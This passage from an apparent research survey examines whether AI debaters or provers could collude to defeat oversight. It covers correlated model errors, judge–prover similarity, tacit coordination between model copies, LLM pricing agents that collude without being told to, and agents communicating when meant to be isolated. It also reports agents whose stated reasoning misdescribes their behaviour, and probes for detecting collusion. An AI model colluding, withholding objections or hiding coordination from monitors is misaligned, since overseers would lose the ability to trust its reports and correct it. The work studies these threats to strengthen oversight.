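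These experiments came closest to testing collusion when Kenton and colleagues prompted Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to defend them to the weakened judge. Training overrode Alice's instructions, and her peak accuracy roughly matched that of ordinary two-turn debate, although Bob kept inventing errors in her correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. The models had no aim of their own to protect, and Alice earned a higher reward by disobeying the prompt. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that debaters who were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, and they rely on starting with models that don't yet do so.

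## Measurements of how alike and how coordinated separate models are

Models from different companies share many of their mistakes, and copies of one model usually make the same arbitrary choice without communicating. The two-prover theorems require isolation, which fails when models pass information to each other, so neither fact breaks it. Both matter more in debate, where Bob may miss an error that he would have made himself, or may not challenge the claims that Alice hopes he will leave alone.

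### Two models that each err 10% of the time

Suppose two models each get 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% × 10% = 1% of the questions. More generally, if each model errs with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

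| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85.5% |
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 9% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.5% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.0% |

A developer who accepts whatever the two models agree on would therefore accept more than five times as many wrong answers as they would if the models' errors were independent. A two-prover proof doesn't have this problem, because the theorems already allow the provers to share plans, and a shared mistake is no different from a shared plan.

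In a debate, it matters how often Bob is wrong when Alice is wrong. If he could object only to mistakes he wouldn't make himself, he would catch 90% of Alice's wrong answers in the independent case and 45% in the correlated one. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since a model told to look for flaws may find one in an answer it would have given. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic was a copy of the model that wrote the answer, and it still helped some judges a great deal.

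### How many mistakes models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. Across 349 models on a second leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models.

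Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee that the models differ. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two.

Later studies measure the correlation itself, usually for panels of models that act as judges. They often convert the correlation *ρ* among *n* judges into an effective number of judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), which is the number of independent judges whose average vote would be equally noisy. At a correlation of 0.5, two judges are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to no more than two.

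Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had given counted as correct. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better, on a benchmark with known answers. The last column applies each correlation to the example above.

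| Judges | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Both wrong, if each errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges made from five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 2.9% |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 6.0% |

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors had been independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two other sets of questions it did worse than the best judge.

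Differences in question difficulty seem to explain only a little of the correlation between judges' errors. Questions that are hard for all models would produce correlated errors even in models with nothing in common, but when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

Mistakes in the answer key are a bigger worry, especially for the most accurate models. Suppose 4% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, and two judges independently make real mistakes on 4% of the questions. Each judge then appears to be about 92% accurate, like the three frontier judges in the table. Their apparent errors have a correlation of about 0.46, almost entirely because both are marked wrong when the key is wrong. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation barely changed, but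 they tested this on the ten weaker judges, which were right only about 63% of the time and so made many real errors. The figure of 0.56 may therefore overstate how many misconceptions the frontier models share.

The same study suggests that if Alice's opponent, Bob, is a weaker model, he will make different mistakes from hers, but also more of them. Frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. The average correlation between a frontier judge and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

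*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A debate would let a lone dissenter argue for a right answer that a vote would discard. However, some of those lone right answers must have been lucky guesses, which the model would have no argument for.

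*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a still higher correlation in forecasting. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were known. He defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. This is weaker evidence of shared false beliefs than it seems, because two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have a correlation of 1 by this measure simply because neither could foresee the outcomes.

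### Judges that resemble the model they judge

A judge can also share mistakes with the prover. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity as agreement beyond what the two models' accuracy would produce by chance. In the 10% example, independent models are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, and correlated ones on 91%. The excess is 9 points out of a possible 18, so the similarity is 0.5. The paper's full measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

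The researchers had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy (the correlations between similarity and score were then 0.35 to 0.65). For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

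Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model's answers as the key for marking other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the wrong answers they shared. It also underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. Oversight mostly concerns the second case, where the prover is stronger than the judge. Unlike these judges, a judge in a debate can read arguments and change its answer, but if it shares a misconception with both debaters, none of them will correct it.

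Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. Errors in the answer key would also exaggerate the trend. If the trend is real, it is a problem for prover-estimator debate, whose stability condition can depend on pieces of evidence that don't all fail together.

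### Matching without talking

Coordinating on an answer is harder than making the same mistake, because each model has to predict what the other will pick. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 models and 301 people. The study used 12 open-ended requests, such as naming a city or a colour, and asked each model 50 times under each of three conditions. In the first, any valid answer would do. In the second, a player won only by giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and in the third, only by giving a different one.

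| How often two players gave the same answer | Copies of one model | Different models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer would do | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Reward for matching | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| Reward for differing | 27% | 9% | 4% |

Copies therefore coordinate better than different models, and different models coordinate better than people. Some of this comes from the models' default tendencies, as the first row shows, but the models also adjusted to the reward. They answered "1" 5.8% of the time when any positive number would do and 78.8% of the time when their answers had to match.

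Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed little, although the models discussed the copy in their written reasoning. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded and fell by 2.0 when differing was rewarded, and either change could be due to chance. Superrationality depends on awareness of being paired with a copy, so this is mild evidence that the models of late 2025 made little use of superrational reasoning, at least in a game where habit already produced most of the coordination.

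Both players won or lost together in all of these conditions, even when the reward was for differing, whereas in a debate Alice's gain is Bob's loss. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether two copies *could* settle on the same claims to leave unchallenged than about whether a debate's incentives would lead them to.

The first row also shows why a random number generator, rather than a model, should choose the questions for isolated provers, since a copy could often guess a model's choice. Instructing the model to choose at random is not enough. When Ballestero and colleagues had models list 100 valid answers, or as many as existed, and pick one at random, two copies picked the same one 12% of the time, compared with 1% for truly random picks from a list of 100.

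In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found more uneven results with over 20 models. They reused multiple-choice questions from earlier studies of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and shuffled the options. When models in the main group tried to match, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious choice often depended on culture. Models from the same family matched more often than a mixed group did.

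More reasoning didn't help the models coordinate. One model often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option on the list, which doesn't lead copies to the same answer when the order keeps changing. Shuffling the options might therefore be a simple way for a developer to remove one cue that copies could use to coordinate.

### Pricing games

In pricing games, unlike matching games, each player has a reason to stop cooperating. Two sellers earn more if both keep prices high, but each can take the other's customers by charging slightly less. Researchers compare the sellers' prices with the competitive price, at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its own price while the other's stayed the same.

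*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, by Sara Fish and colleagues, introduced much of this work. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that their agents kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and that small changes in the prompt's wording made a large difference. An agent tended to raise or lower its price after its rival did the same, so undercutting brought retaliation.

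In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how alike the sellers were. They told "patient" agents to care about long-run profit and "myopic" ones to care about immediate profit. Most of the agents ran on versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one a larger model than the other | 21% |
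| One patient agent and one myopic agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Here, having the same aim and information mattered more than being models of the same size. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. Pairing a strong debater with a weaker one from the same family may therefore not prevent collusion, though this result doesn't settle what would happen between models from rival companies.

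How an agent receives information and gives its answer can matter as much as which model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that set one price per period after reading the full history of both sellers' prices could keep prices high against a copy of themselves. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits and occasionally updated a set of probabilities over prices drifted towards the competitive price.

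Provers in an oversight protocol differ from these sellers in what they can see and what they can gain. The sellers exchange no messages, but each sees the other's prices over many rounds, and a price can work as a signal or a threat. Isolated provers see nothing of each other. Debaters see each other's statements, but only for one short debate, and unlike the sellers, they can both gain from cooperating only if they care about something besides the score. The pricing games show that language models can pass up an immediate gain to protect a shared one without being told to, and a debater who withholds a winning objection would be doing much the same.

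### Passing information and detecting collusion

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately were communicating with one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A protocol that relies on isolated provers therefore needs evidence that they are isolated, because an instruction or a system diagram does not prove it.

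Reading what models write is an unreliable way to catch collusion. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) ran 300-round pricing games with nine models and compared each model's stated reasoning with its behaviour. All three proprietary models kept prices above the competitive level with both two and three sellers. The most collusive model was open about its cooperative intent but gave a poor account of what drove its prices. With three sellers, GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of which rivals' prices it was reacting to, but still colluded.

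Another approach is to look inside the models. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* describes how researchers at the university's Witt Lab trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activity inside each agent. They then combined the results across the group, for example by checking whether a few agents stood apart from the rest.

The probes did best on a card game in which one player secretly passed information to a teammate through ordinary-looking conversation. The researchers scored them by how often they ranked a colluding game above an honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method for each of four model families scored between 0.99 and 1.00, even though the probes had been trained on a very different task. Claude Sonnet 5, reading the same conversations for suspicious behaviour, flagged every game as collusion. The probes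 were less reliable on the other scenarios, which included committee votes and sabotaged code reviews.

If collusion were rare, even a very good detector would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose one debate in 10,000 involves collusion, and a detector catches every such case but also flags 1% of honest debates. It would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. Developers could still use it to decide which debates to examine more closely. Probes require access to a model's internals, which developers have for their own models.

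It is less clear that probes would catch debaters that coordinate without communicating. In the card game, the players pass a hidden message that both must process, but a debater that drops an objection because it expects its copy to do the same sends no message. To test for this, researchers could plant flaws that a debater has already shown it can find, then compare how often it points them out when the claim is harmless and when the claim concerns its own oversight. Silence only in the second case would reveal the behavior without anyone having to examine the model's internals.
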